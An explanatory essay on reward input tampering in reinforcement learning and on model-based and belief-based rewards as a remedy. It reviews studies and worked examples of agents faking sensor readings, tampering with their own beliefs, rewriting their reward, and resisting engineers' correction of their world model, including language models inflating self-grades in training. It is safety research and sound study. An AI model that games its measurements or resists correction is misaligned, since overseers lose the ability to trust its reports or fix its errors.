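# Model-based rewards as a solution to reward input tampering

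## Reward input tampering and how to diagnose it

In reinforcement learning, a computer system called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings higher rewards. The reward is calculated from information about the world, which usually comes from sensors. Reward input tampering occurs when an agent corrupts this information and so collects reward without doing its task. Model-based rewards, a proposed remedy that goes back to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard in 2012, are calculated from the agent's own model of the world instead of from the raw readings.

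In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car earns reward for reaching its destination, and the reward program detects arrival using a GPS receiver. The car discovers a bug in the receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination without going there, and it stops driving. The example belongs to a line of work that began with *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019), which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues reworked for the journal *Synthese* in 2021.

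The state is the true condition of the world at a given moment, such as the car's position. An observation is what the sensors report about the state. An environment is partially observable when observations leave part of the state hidden. The reward process is everything that produces the reward: the sensors, the implemented reward function (the program that turns information into a number) and any updates to that program. Input tampering depends on partial observability, because a reward function with direct access to the state would not rely on sensor readings that the agent could corrupt.

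### Three faults that look alike from outside

An agent that earns high reward for bad work may have done one of three things.

- **Reward function tampering.** The agent changes the implemented reward function itself, through its code or through the feedback that trains it. An agent might break into the computer that runs the program and rewrite it so that every outcome scores full marks.
- **Reward input tampering.** The agent leaves the program alone and corrupts the information that the program receives. Gluing a picture of the finished job in front of the camera would do it.
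- **Reward gaming.** The agent touches no part of the reward process and exploits a badly specified reward. In a boat-racing game that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe, an agent circled a small lagoon and hit the same targets again and again, losing every race. The program worked as written; the designers had written the wrong one.

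The boundaries between these problems are not always clear. Everitt and Hutter imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, or perhaps causes a buffer overflow, a memory error in software. The short circuit would corrupt the input and the overflow might corrupt the program, so the same behaviour could need different repairs. They also concede that input tampering is in a sense a kind of gaming, since a reward function that rewards anything resembling a diamond is itself badly specified. The distinction is still useful because a better scoring rule would fix the boat, whereas no rule that uses only the current GPS reading can fix the car once that reading is false. The popular term "wireheading" blurs these distinctions, because some authors use it for rewriting the reward program and others for corrupting the measurement.

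A reward function depends on an assumed link between task-relevant features of the world and what the sensors report. Some variation in the link is harmless, such as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. Input tampering begins when the agent pushes the link outside the range that the designer intended. A rough test is to imagine changing the feature and ask whether the reading would follow. If the car moved a mile, a working GPS reading would move a mile too, but after the exploit the reading would stay at the destination.

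A camera with a photograph in front of it still records the photograph accurately, so the fault shows up only when its output is compared with the task-relevant features, not with the full state. The designer therefore has to specify which features are relevant and how much variation is acceptable. Without that judgement, the formalism cannot settle borderline cases, such as a cleaning robot that looks away from a mess.

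### How sure an agent has to be before it cheats

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out when an agent does better by corrupting its own input. They imagined a "delusion box", a programmable filter between the world and the agent's senses. Each action consists of an ordinary action on the world and a piece of code that the box applies to the observation before it reaches the agent. At first the code leaves observations unchanged. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to output the maximum reward forever.

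The agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box in a world that contains one. Using the box is then worth at least

P × 1,

because the box pays 1 if it exists and the worst result otherwise is 0. Leaving the box alone is worth at most

P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r̄),

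which generously assumes perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent prefers the box once the first quantity exceeds the second. That gives P(2 − r̄) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is 2/3 when r̄ = 0.5. An agent that expects zero reward from honest work switches at 1/2, and one that expects 0.9 switches at about 0.91.

Both bounds favor honest work over using the box, so the agent switches no later than the point the formula gives. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.5 whether or not the box exists, and that a failed attempt to use the box earns none. The agent then switches as soon as P exceeds 0.5.

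Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent resembles the GPS car more closely, because it judges its own success from its observations. In their set-up, the value of reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. If honest success takes ten steps and the box can fake the required observation in one, the agent uses the box by the time P, the probability it assigns to this shortcut existing, exceeds 2^(1−10), which is 1 in 512.

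These arguments concern ideal planners. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, looked for the same incentive in trained systems. They first proved a limiting case. If a manipulating action is always available and always gives a reward of 1, while honest actions give at most some r below 1, manipulation beats every honest action by at least 1 − r. They then had two small language models answer questions and grade their own answers, using the grade as the training reward. On summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. A control version rewarded by an external score reached an accuracy of about 0.20.

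Part of the inflation was overconfidence. On the same task, models overstated their accuracy by about 0.55 even when their self-grades had no effect on reward, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Control over the measurement added the difference, about 0.37. The experiment made tampering as easy as possible, since the model picks its own reading. It is good evidence that the incentive shapes training, but weak evidence about whether a model would find a hidden route to its sensors.

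### Reading a causal influence diagram

A reviewer of a real system rarely knows P or r̄, but drawing a causal influence diagram requires only knowing what can affect what. Round nodes are chance events, including states and observations. Squares are the agent's decisions, and diamonds, also called utility nodes, are rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing causally affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides.

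Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain instrumental goals with a one-step example in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. The agent sees the starting state S1 and picks an action A1. S1 and A1 produce the next state S2, which determines the reward R2. The agent would benefit from a better S1, but its action comes too late to change it. It can change S2 and benefits from doing so. An instrumental goal is an event that the agent can cause and that in turn raises its reward. On the diagram, a directed path from the action through the event to the reward indicates a possible instrumental goal.

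The absence of such a path is strong evidence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Agent Incentives* for diagrams with one decision, which can represent the choice of a whole policy (a complete rule for acting). If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to a node X, the decision can't affect X, and if none leads from X to a reward, changing X can't affect any reward. In either case, the agent can't increase its reward through X, whatever the numerical relationships between the nodes.

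The presence of a path proves much less, only that some set of numbers compatible with the diagram would create the incentive. In the system under review, the effect might be zero, or the agent might get more reward without tampering. These diagrams contain no quantities, so they cannot be used to rank incentives.

A missing path means that the agent has no incentive to tamper, but it may still do so by accident. For example, a robot may knock over a camera even if it has nothing to gain from doing so. The conclusion also depends on the diagram being accurate. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) points to a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of ordinary moves makes the system run arbitrary code. A diagram drawn from the game's rules would omit the arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps score.

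The same work gives another rule, on which the case for model-based rewards relies heavily. When a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent has a reason to make it more informative but no other reason to influence it. Consider software that recommends a daily calorie intake to keep its user fit, using the step count from a fitness tracker. Physical activity affects fitness directly, so the software would benefit from increasing it. The step count affects fitness only through the software's recommendation. Faking the count would gain nothing, because the software already controls the recommendation and would only be choosing it with worse information. Upgrading the tracker's firmware would help by making the count more accurate. The rule assumes that the agent's later actions serve the same objective as its present action. Current-reward-function optimisation,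 which scores predicted futures with the reward function the agent has now, can break this assumption.

### Rocks, diamonds and a dirty lens

Everitt and Hutter apply these tools to a small grid of tiles where the agent's task is to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only the four tiles to its upper right. The reward function uses the same observations and gives reward for each diamond that the latest one shows inside the goal area. Two special tiles corrupt these observations. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible tiles, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures stuck to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all vanish and its observations are accurate again.

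The reward is one point per diamond per time step, so delivering the grid's only real diamond earns 1 point a step. Four fake diamonds earn 4 points a step even though the agent delivers no real one, provided that all four visible tiles lie inside the goal area when the agent looks at it. If only two of the tiles do, the fakes earn 2 points a step, and if only one does, they earn 1, the same as delivering the real diamond.

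Setting up the fakes also takes time. Suppose the agent needs nine more steps to prepare four fakes than to deliver the real diamond, and let T be the number of steps left once delivering the real diamond would start to earn reward. Delivering it earns T points and tampering earns 4(T − 9), so tampering earns more only when T is greater than 12. If T is 10, delivering the diamond earns 10 points and tampering earns 4.

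In the diagram, Θ^O2 stands for the observation function at time 2, the relation between the true state and what the camera reports. The tampering path is

A1 → Θ^O2 → O2 → R2.

The first action changes the observation function, which changes the observation, which changes the reward. The designer wants the path A1 → S2 → O2 → R2, in which the agent moves the diamond and the camera records it. Both paths pass through O2, so a reward function that reads only O2 cannot distinguish them. The tampering path does not pass through any later action of the agent, so the informativeness rule offers no protection against it. Everitt and Hutter conclude in Claim 6 of the 2021 version that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs of its reward function. The word "may" is needed because the same diagram covers an episode with ten steps left and one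 with a hundred, and the arithmetic above shows that the incentive to tamper can differ between them.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in text versions of similar gridworlds. In one, Tomato Watering, the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the reward it observed and 3.41 on a hidden score for tomatoes it had actually watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with exploitation of the observation channel. It is weaker evidence of an instrumental goal, because the prompts did not tell the models what earned reward, and a model might find the exploit by chance without planning to corrupt its observations.

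In the gridworld, the agent and the reward function share a camera. This weakens the agent's incentive to tamper with the reward input, because the agent also uses the observation O2 to choose its next action A2, which affects later reward. If it covers all four visible tiles with fake diamonds, it can no longer see where anything is. The incentive doesn't disappear, though, because an agent that remembers the way to the goal area can get there without a clear view.

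If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera without blocking its own view. Ring and Orseau's agents differ in a similar way. Their reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only the reward in its observation and still receives information about the world, while their goal-seeking agent has to replace the observations themselves and so blinds itself. Giving the reward function a separate, well-guarded camera therefore makes tampering harder but gives the agent more reason to try it, and Everitt and Hutter do not expect such safeguards to hold as agents become more capable.

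## Computing reward from the agent's world model

A reward function that depends only on the camera's output gives the same reward for a delivered diamond as for a picture of one. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent use its observations to work out what the world is like, and that the reward depend on that conclusion. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight and silent, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he wants them to be well, he has a reason to avoid anything that would stop him from knowing how they are.

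### Infer a model, then score its states

Hibbard calls the quantity an agent maximises its utility, which plays the same role as reward. The agent first takes its history h, the full record of its actions and observations, and finds the program that best explains it:

λ(h) = the program q with the highest P(h | q) × ρ(q).

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce those observations in response to those actions. ρ(q) is the prior probability of q, which halves with each extra bit of program length. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 produces this record with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a fair-coin program produces it with probability 0.125. If the fair-coin program is even one bit shorter, the agent picks it. With a much longer record in the same proportions, the agent would pick the other program.

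The chosen program, q0, has internal states that the agent cannot observe directly. Let z be one possible history of those states. The utility of h is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q0) × u_q0(h, z).

The designer's function u_q0 scores each possible course of events, and the agent averages the scores, weighting each by the probability of that course of events given the record.

The agent's record has to include its actions as well as its observations. It could not tell from observations alone which ones had been tampered with. Recording its actions lets it learn that some actions overwrite its observations, so it can stop treating the overwritten observations as evidence.

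### Two worlds with a blindfold

Hibbard's first example is a world of three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, but this result is flipped with probability 0.01. The agent observes s and v but never r. It also has a switch that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses, which makes the switch a small delusion box. At each step the agent guesses r and earns 1 if the guess is right.

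The agent starts without a model, so it has to discover that r exists. Hibbard argues that a long enough training period makes this very likely. With the switch off, the two observations mostly run through a repeating cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position among seven. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes as if nothing had happened, so something outside the observations must be storing the position. Hibbard tested 1,458 candidate models of the minimum length with a short program, and only the true rules fitted. He calls this an argument and not a proof, because coincidences in the record could favour a wrong model.

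He states in Proposition 3 that an agent with this model and this utility function will not use the switch. If the agent assigns probability p to r being true, it earns the larger of p and 1 − p on average by making its best guess. This average is 0.5 when the agent has no idea whether r is true and 1 when it is certain, so it can earn more only by knowing more about r.

An agent that leaves the switch alone earns 1 at every step, but one that uses it loses reward because it becomes less certain of r. The current r is the previous s, so one step after its last clear view the agent still knows r for certain. After two steps, it needs a value of s that it never saw, which it can calculate from earlier values with probability 0.99 of being right. The probability is still 0.99 after three steps, because the calculation again depends on one unseen random event. After four steps it depends on two,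 and the agent is right if neither reversed the result or both did, which has probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. The probability falls to about 0.66 after a hundred steps and keeps drifting towards 0.5.

The deterrent is weak at first, since the agent loses only a hundredth of a point for a single blind step. That is enough here because the agent gains nothing from using the switch. An agent with another reason to cover its sensors, such as saving power, might accept a loss of that size.

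Hibbard's second example is closer to the car with the faulty GPS receiver, because the agent can observe the variable that determines its utility. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one, and the agent earns 1 when its previous action matches the current value. An agent that watches the variable is certain of its value on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875, while an agent that blinds itself averages 0.5. If Hibbard had compared the action with the observation instead of the modelled variable, the agent could have averaged 1 by using its switch to make every observation match its action.

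Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that any broad class of agents avoids deluding itself. In both examples, the agent's actions don't affect the world and it can only guess, so it never faces a choice between doing a job and faking it. The result also relies on randomness. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, and its utility function assigns no value to further observation, so it would neither gain nor lose by blinding itself.

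### Scoring simulated states

In their 2019 preprint, Everitt and Hutter applied the idea to agents that can change the world. They set out two planning procedures, both of which start with an observation function and a transition function that describes how actions change the state. Both infer the current state from past actions and observations, simulate the future under each possible policy, and choose the policy with the highest total reward. The procedures are identical except that Algorithm 8 scores each simulated step k with R(O_k), the reward for the observation, while Algorithm 9 keeps the simulated states and scores each step with R(S_k), the reward for the state.

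Suppose a cleaning robot can either try to clean a room, which works with probability 0.7, or tape a picture of a clean room over its camera. If it tapes the camera, the room ends up clean with probability 0.1, but the camera always shows a clean room. Let the reward for a clean room be 1, and let the camera be accurate when it isn't taped. Algorithm 8 scores taping at 1.0 and cleaning at 0.7, so the robot tapes the camera. Algorithm 9 scores taping at 0.1 and cleaning at 0.7, so the robot cleans. Both robots make the same predictions, including that the tape will make the camera image false.

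In the causal influence diagram for Algorithm 9, the arrow into the reward R2 comes from the state S2 instead of the observation O2. This removes the tampering path A1 → Θ^O2 → O2 → R2. The observation function can now affect reward only through a later action, along the path Θ^O2 → O2 → A2 → S3 → R3. The informativeness rule therefore applies, so the agent has a reason to keep its camera clear but no reason to corrupt it. Claim 10 of the preprint is that model-based rewards remove the incentive to tamper with observations.

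Everitt and Hutter drew this diagram from the agent's point of view, to show how the agent scores the futures it simulates. The states are available in these simulations because the agent's own model generates them. The arrow from S2 to R2 does not stand for a physical connection, because no real reward program can read the true state.

Claim 10 therefore depends on the model's accuracy. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that inaccurate models cause simpler and more serious failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This reply works for models that are generally inaccurate, but less well for a model that is wrong only about the camera. A robot that has seen the room only through its camera might conclude that tape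 cleans rooms, and Algorithm 9 would then score the tape at 1.0.

Everitt and Hutter also considered still basing reward on observations but scoring predicted futures with today's observation function, as if the camera could never change. The robot would then get no extra reward from the tape, because it would score the picture that an untaped camera would have taken. They do not recommend this, because the designer would have to supply the observation function. The relation between a room and its image is complex and mostly outside the designer's control, whereas the reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer.

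### Why corrupted observations cannot raise the average

A robot that plans with Algorithm 9 scores the states it predicts now. A robot rewarded for what it will believe later also gains nothing from the tape, provided it remembers the tape. The camera shows a clean room whether or not the room is clean, so the image is no evidence, and the robot's belief in success stays at 0.1. If the robot instead tries to clean the room and then gets a clear look, its belief is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the other 30%, which averages 0.7. In both cases, the average later belief equals the present prediction.

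This holds in general. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent now gives to a future state s under some plan, and let o range over the observations it might then receive. By the law of total probability,

Σ_o P(o) × P(s | o) = p(s).

Suppose the reward for a belief b is the expected value of a state reward, Σ_s b(s) × r(s). The average of this reward over all possible observations is Σ_s p(s) × r(s), where p(s) is the prior probability of state s. This average does not depend on the observation function, so the agent can change how its later beliefs are spread out by corrupting the camera, but it cannot raise its average reward. Hibbard's utility is an average of this kind, except that his agent's own guess affects the score.

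Corrupted observations also lead to worse decisions later. *Convex Is Back* (2025), a work on planning under uncertainty, uses the fact that the value of acting optimally is a convex function of the agent's belief. This means that the value at an average of several beliefs is never higher than the average of the values at those beliefs, so an agent that observes before acting does at least as well, on average, as one that doesn't. Hibbard's "larger of p and 1 − p" is one such convex function.

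The averaging argument requires that the reward be an expected state reward and that the agent update its beliefs correctly, using a model that includes the effects of its own tampering. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that meets the first requirement and shows how the second could fail. The system trains agents whose event detectors make mistakes. It keeps a probability for each stage of the task and gives the agent the expected reward over those stages. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, this equals the rise in the belief that the task has succeeded minus the rise in the belief that it has failed.

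In one example from Parac and colleagues, an agent looks for coffee in an office with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. Its detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. When the detector fires, the probability of being at a machine rises from about 0.019 to 0.65, but it fires rarely enough that the average probability after a reading is still 0.019. Parac and colleagues treat the detector's error rates as fixed, so if an agent could jam the detector to make it always fire, the calculation would return 0.65 on every square, about 35 times the true probability. Their agents had no way to do this, so the result is hypothetical.

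### Belief-based rewards in the 2021 version

In the 2021 version, Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors renamed the proposal "belief-based rewards" and dropped Claim 10. The reward function now takes as input the agent's belief state B_t, which may be a probability for each possible state of the world or the internal state of a neural network. The new name describes a real system better, since a program can read the agent's memory but not the true state of the world.

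The change also brings observations back into the diagram. In the combined model in the appendix, the tampering path returns with the belief state as an extra step:

A1 → Θ^O2 → O2 → B2 → R2.

The informativeness rule does not cover this path, so the diagram alone can no longer rule out an incentive to tamper with the camera. Everitt and Hutter still conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the task is complete. Their new formal claims concern influence on the predictive model, not on the camera.

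If the reward is an expected state reward, the averaging argument shows that corrupting the camera gains the agent nothing along the path through the belief state. But a reward function that takes a belief state as input can be any function of that belief. Algorithm 9 always computes an expected state reward because it scores individual simulated states. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) describes how this difference affects a planner. With an expected state reward, the planner can average the rewards of single simulated states without bias. With other belief-dependent rewards, it has to estimate the whole belief, so the paper's planner carries a batch of simulated states through every step.

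Researchers already use rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs. Molloy (2026) explains in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* that a standard partially observable decision problem allows only rewards that are linear in the belief, meaning expected state rewards. A wider class, called ρ-POMDPs, allows any function of the belief. The reward can then favor certainty, which suits a robot that has to locate something, or uncertainty, which suits a system designed to protect privacy. An agent rewarded for uncertainty gains directly by covering its camera.

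### Rewards that require a level of confidence

Everitt and Hutter suggest that the reward function need only reward the agent when it is clear that the task has been completed, which would encourage the agent to make its success visible. A natural way to implement this is with a threshold, giving a reward of 1 if the agent's belief in success is at least 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The following calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows that a threshold can reward an agent for blurring its own sensor.

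Let the task have succeeded with probability 0.5. A perfectly clear sensor leaves the agent certain either way, so it earns 1 half the time and averages 0.5. Now suppose the agent adjusts the sensor so that it always reports success after a success and also reports success after one failure in nine. When the agent receives a report of success, its belief is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/9) = 0.9,

which is just enough for the reward. Such reports arrive with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/9 = 0.556, so the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.556. With a threshold of 0.6, the sensor can report success after two failures in three, and the average reward rises to 0.833. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent earns the full reward without looking at all.

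The agent's beliefs are accurate in all of these cases. At the 0.9 threshold, it believes that nine out of ten reports of success are true, and they are. It gains by having a few failures reported as successes, so that its belief after such a report just meets the threshold. The average belief is still 0.5, as the averaging argument requires, but the reward no longer depends on the average. Economists study the same manoeuvre as "Bayesian persuasion", in which one party designs a signal to influence another who interprets it correctly, except that here the agent is both parties.

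Thomas and colleagues describe an agent that monitors a museum and earns a reward when its belief that a visitor is in any one location exceeds a threshold. This reward gives the agent no reason to blur its sensor, because a clear view makes it certain of the visitor's location, wherever that is. The incentive to blur the sensor arises when the reward requires confidence in one favourable outcome, such as a task being finished.

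A high threshold limits how much the agent can gain by blurring. If success has probability p and the threshold t is above p, the agent can reach the threshold with probability at most p/t, because its average belief must remain p. At a threshold of 0.9, the robot with the tape could therefore earn at most 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111, far less than the 0.7 from honest work.

A robot rewarded according to its belief that the room is clean can still gain by avoiding inspection once the work is done. Suppose the reward is 1 if the robot's probability of success is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and that after cleaning, this probability is 0.9, which is above the threshold. If the robot inspects the room with a clear camera, it receives 0.9 on average, because there is a 10% chance it will find that it failed. If it doesn't look, its belief stays at 0.9 and it receives 1. Setting the reward equal to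 the belief removes this incentive. The robot then receives 0.9 on average whether it looks or not, and it gains by looking if it still has time to clean what it missed.

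## Choosing which version of the world model scores the future

If reward depends on beliefs, an agent might corrupt the beliefs instead of the camera. Suppose the cleaning robot can retrain its world model to interpret every camera image as a clean room. The room will end up clean with probability 0.1, the same as with the tape, but the robot will be certain that it succeeded. Everitt and Hutter call this belief tampering and compare it to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which lets people choose to believe that the world is perfect.

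### Why an agent gains nothing by fooling its later self

In the 2019 preprint, the robot uses its current beliefs to choose between plans. An action can change a later belief about the room by changing the room, or by changing only the belief. Algorithm 9 scores the simulated room, so retraining the model scores 0.1, against 0.7 for cleaning. The robot can predict its later certainty, but that certainty adds nothing to the score. Claim 11 of the preprint is that none of the agents it considers has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs. A model-based reward function takes beliefs as its input, so agents that optimise model-based rewards have no incentive to tamper with that input (Claim 12).

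A causal influence diagram can only partly confirm this. The diagram already represents the agent's beliefs, so a node for those beliefs would have to contain the whole diagram. Everitt and Hutter instead add a node for the agent's memory. Every path from the memory to a later reward passes through one of the agent's actions, so the informativeness rule applies, and the agent has no reason to erase an inconvenient fact from its memory. They acknowledge that the memory node covers many kinds of belief tampering but not all.

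According to a footnote in the preprint, an agent would tamper if its designer replaced the predicted future states with predicted future "mental states" and based the reward on the beliefs in them. Retraining the model would then score 1.0, while cleaning would still score 0.7.

Algorithm 7 in the 2021 version looks very similar, because it also scores future belief states. It values a policy π at

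V(π) = E[ Σ_i R(B_i; Θ^R_t) | b_t, Θ^PM_t, π ],

where b_t is the present belief state, B_i is the belief state at a later step i, and Θ^R_t and Θ^PM_t are the present reward function and predictive model. The protection comes from computing every B_i with the present model. If the robot retrains its model and leaves the room alone, the camera will still show a mess nine times out of ten. The present model reads those images as a mess, so the average belief in success is 0.1 and the retraining gains nothing.

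A programmer could lose this protection without changing the formula, for example if B_i comes from a network trained to predict what the robot's memory will actually contain at step i. The network would correctly predict the false certainty, and the robot would receive reward for it. A reviewer therefore has to check both whether the reward function takes beliefs as input and which model produces the future belief states. Using the present model does not solve the threshold problem, which arises even when the agent interprets its readings correctly.

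### When the predictive model changes

An agent's predictive model can change over time, and the new model may encode the same belief differently. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. The old model stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and the new one stores it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 is a clean room and the reward function returns the first number. With the old model, a robot that is 90% sure the room is clean receives a reward of 0.9. With the new model, it receives 0.1 for the same confidence and would receive more by making a mess. Either ordinary retraining or tampering could cause this reversal. The agent would then be time-inconsistent, because its later selves would pursue a different objective from its present self.

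A designer can have the agent take this into account when it plans. Such an agent, which Everitt and Hutter call TI-considering, predicts what its later selves will do with their own models and scores the outcome with its present model. This creates the path

A1 → Θ^PM2 → A2 → B3 → R3,

in which the present action changes the next predictive model, which changes the next action and so the later belief and reward. The path passes through one of the agent's own actions, but the informativeness rule doesn't apply, because the later action serves a different objective. Claim 8 is that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It could also accept a new model that came with a matching change to the reward function, such as returning the second number instead of the first.

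An agent with this goal protects its model against accidents, such as a failing disk, but it can also protect the model's mistakes. For example, the robot that wrongly learned that tape cleans rooms scores taping at 1.0 and cleaning at 0.7. If engineers correct the model, the robot's later self will clean, which the present model scores at 0.7. A TI-considering robot would give up as much as 0.3 of its reward to stop the engineers.

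A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions with its present model. Retraining therefore changes nothing in the futures it scores, and no path leads from the next predictive model to a reward. Claim 9 is that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence the predictive model. The designer must also make the agent assume that its later selves will not treat a new model as information about the world. Otherwise, it might want to influence the model to learn something. With this design, the mistaken robot would let the engineers correct it, but it would do nothing about the failing disk. A TI-ignoring agent can also waste effort. Everitt and Hutter describe one with a changing reward function that pushes rocks into the goal area and later removes them to make room for diamonds.

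Everitt and Hutter leave the choice to the designer, who has to weigh protection from accidents against the ability to make changes. The TI-ignoring design seems safer while engineers still expect to find errors in the model, because they can guard against a disk failure with a backup but may have no easy way around an agent that resists correction. The training method may also determine the choice by default. Everitt and Hutter cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions an agent actually takes, may be naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available actions whatever the agent does, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

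Claims 8 and 9 assume that the predictive model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a building manager reads the robot's model and orders cleaning supplies whenever the model predicts a shortage. The robot could then get more supplies by making its model predict shortages. The TI-ignoring design would not remove this incentive, because the effect does not depend on any later action of the robot. Engineers who monitor an agent's beliefs and act on what they find also break the assumption.

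The claims also assume a fixed reward function. This assumption fails when engineers update the function based on users' feedback, or when the agent can rewrite it.

### Why the reward function needs the same treatment

An agent that plans over beliefs can still gain by rewriting its reward function if it receives the rewards the new function assigns. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a result of this kind for partially observable worlds. The agent has an action called REWIRE that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄, which is more than twice the largest ordinary reward. If the agent multiplies rewards by γ for each step of delay, REWIRE is worth r̄/(1 − γ). With ordinary rewards of at most 1, r̄ = 2.5 and γ = 0.9, REWIRE is worth 25, while continuing to collect ordinary rewards is worth at most 10. REWIRE is worth more under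 every belief the agent might have, so making its beliefs more accurate does not help.

Nayebi's agent uses beliefs only for planning, and its ordinary reward is a function of the state and the action. The argument carries over to belief-based rewards, because the rewritten reward is a constant that does not depend on beliefs either, but not to current-reward-function optimisation, because the agent's present reward function never gives the 2.5. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 1 per step and REWIRE uses up one step. A TI-ignoring agent scores honest work at 10 and REWIRE at 9, since it assumes it will carry on working afterwards. A TI-considering agent scores REWIRE at 9 or less, because its later selves would get the same reward whether or not they worked.

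Algorithm 7 already combines the two ideas, since it keeps both Θ^R_t and Θ^PM_t fixed at their current versions. Everitt and Hutter conclude that reward tampering is not an instrumental goal for the combined agent under reasonable assumptions. One assumption is that the reward function, like the predictive model, is private. If others could see it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

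*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a related method on trained agents. The method predicts the policy an agent would have after learning from an experience, and compares its score with that of a policy trained without the experience. In one environment, a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to +10, although diamonds are still worth more under the true objective. Across all the tasks, agents using the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In Tomato Watering, however, the method worked only with a transition model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes, rather than one that represented dry tomatoes as watered.

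### Policies that exploit their own world model

Claims 11 and 12 treat the planner and the world model as a single agent. That agent has no reason to make its model wrong, but it may still act on errors the model already contains. The incentives are worse when engineers train a policy inside a learned model, because the model is then the policy's environment and training reinforces any behavior the model overvalues.

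In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy inside a learned version of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or extinguished fireballs already in the air. A "temperature" setting controlled how random the simulation was. At a temperature of 0.10, the policy averaged 2,086 in the simulation and 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 of a random policy. This result had little to do with the policy learning to cheat, because the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever it did. At a temperature of 1.15, the policy averaged 918 in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

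Everitt and Hutter reply in the preprint that such failures may be more benign than reward tampering, because they usually make the agent ineffective, whereas an agent that tampers with its reward often remains capable while it pursues the wrong goal. The score of 193 and a recent robotics study support their view. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies inside learned simulators of a four-legged robot and tested them in a separate physics model. Every simulator trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced failing policies. Some of these failures may come from inaccuracy rather than exploitation, and Singh did not test the policies on a real robot.

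Other recent systems stay capable while exploiting their models. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that moves a cube with a robot arm. One of its world models predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. The planner exploited this error and still succeeded in 92.7% of easy tasks and 83.4% of hard ones. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found similar imagined grasps in a model that generates video. In their tests, an earlier method that trains policies entirely inside a learned model raised average success on simulated tasks from 40.5% to 50.9%, but did not improve it on the longest tasks.

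An agent can also become competent first and start exploiting its simulator later. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained language agents with another language model playing the user. When the simulated user ran at a low temperature, training reward rose quickly and stayed high, but the agents' performance rose and then fell when a different model played the user.

These systems show that a model can be good enough for skilled action and still wrong in places, although their failures were mistakes such as missed grasps, and none of them competently pursued a harmful goal. The reply is not very reassuring when the model is wrong about what counts as success, as with the robot that believes tape cleans rooms.

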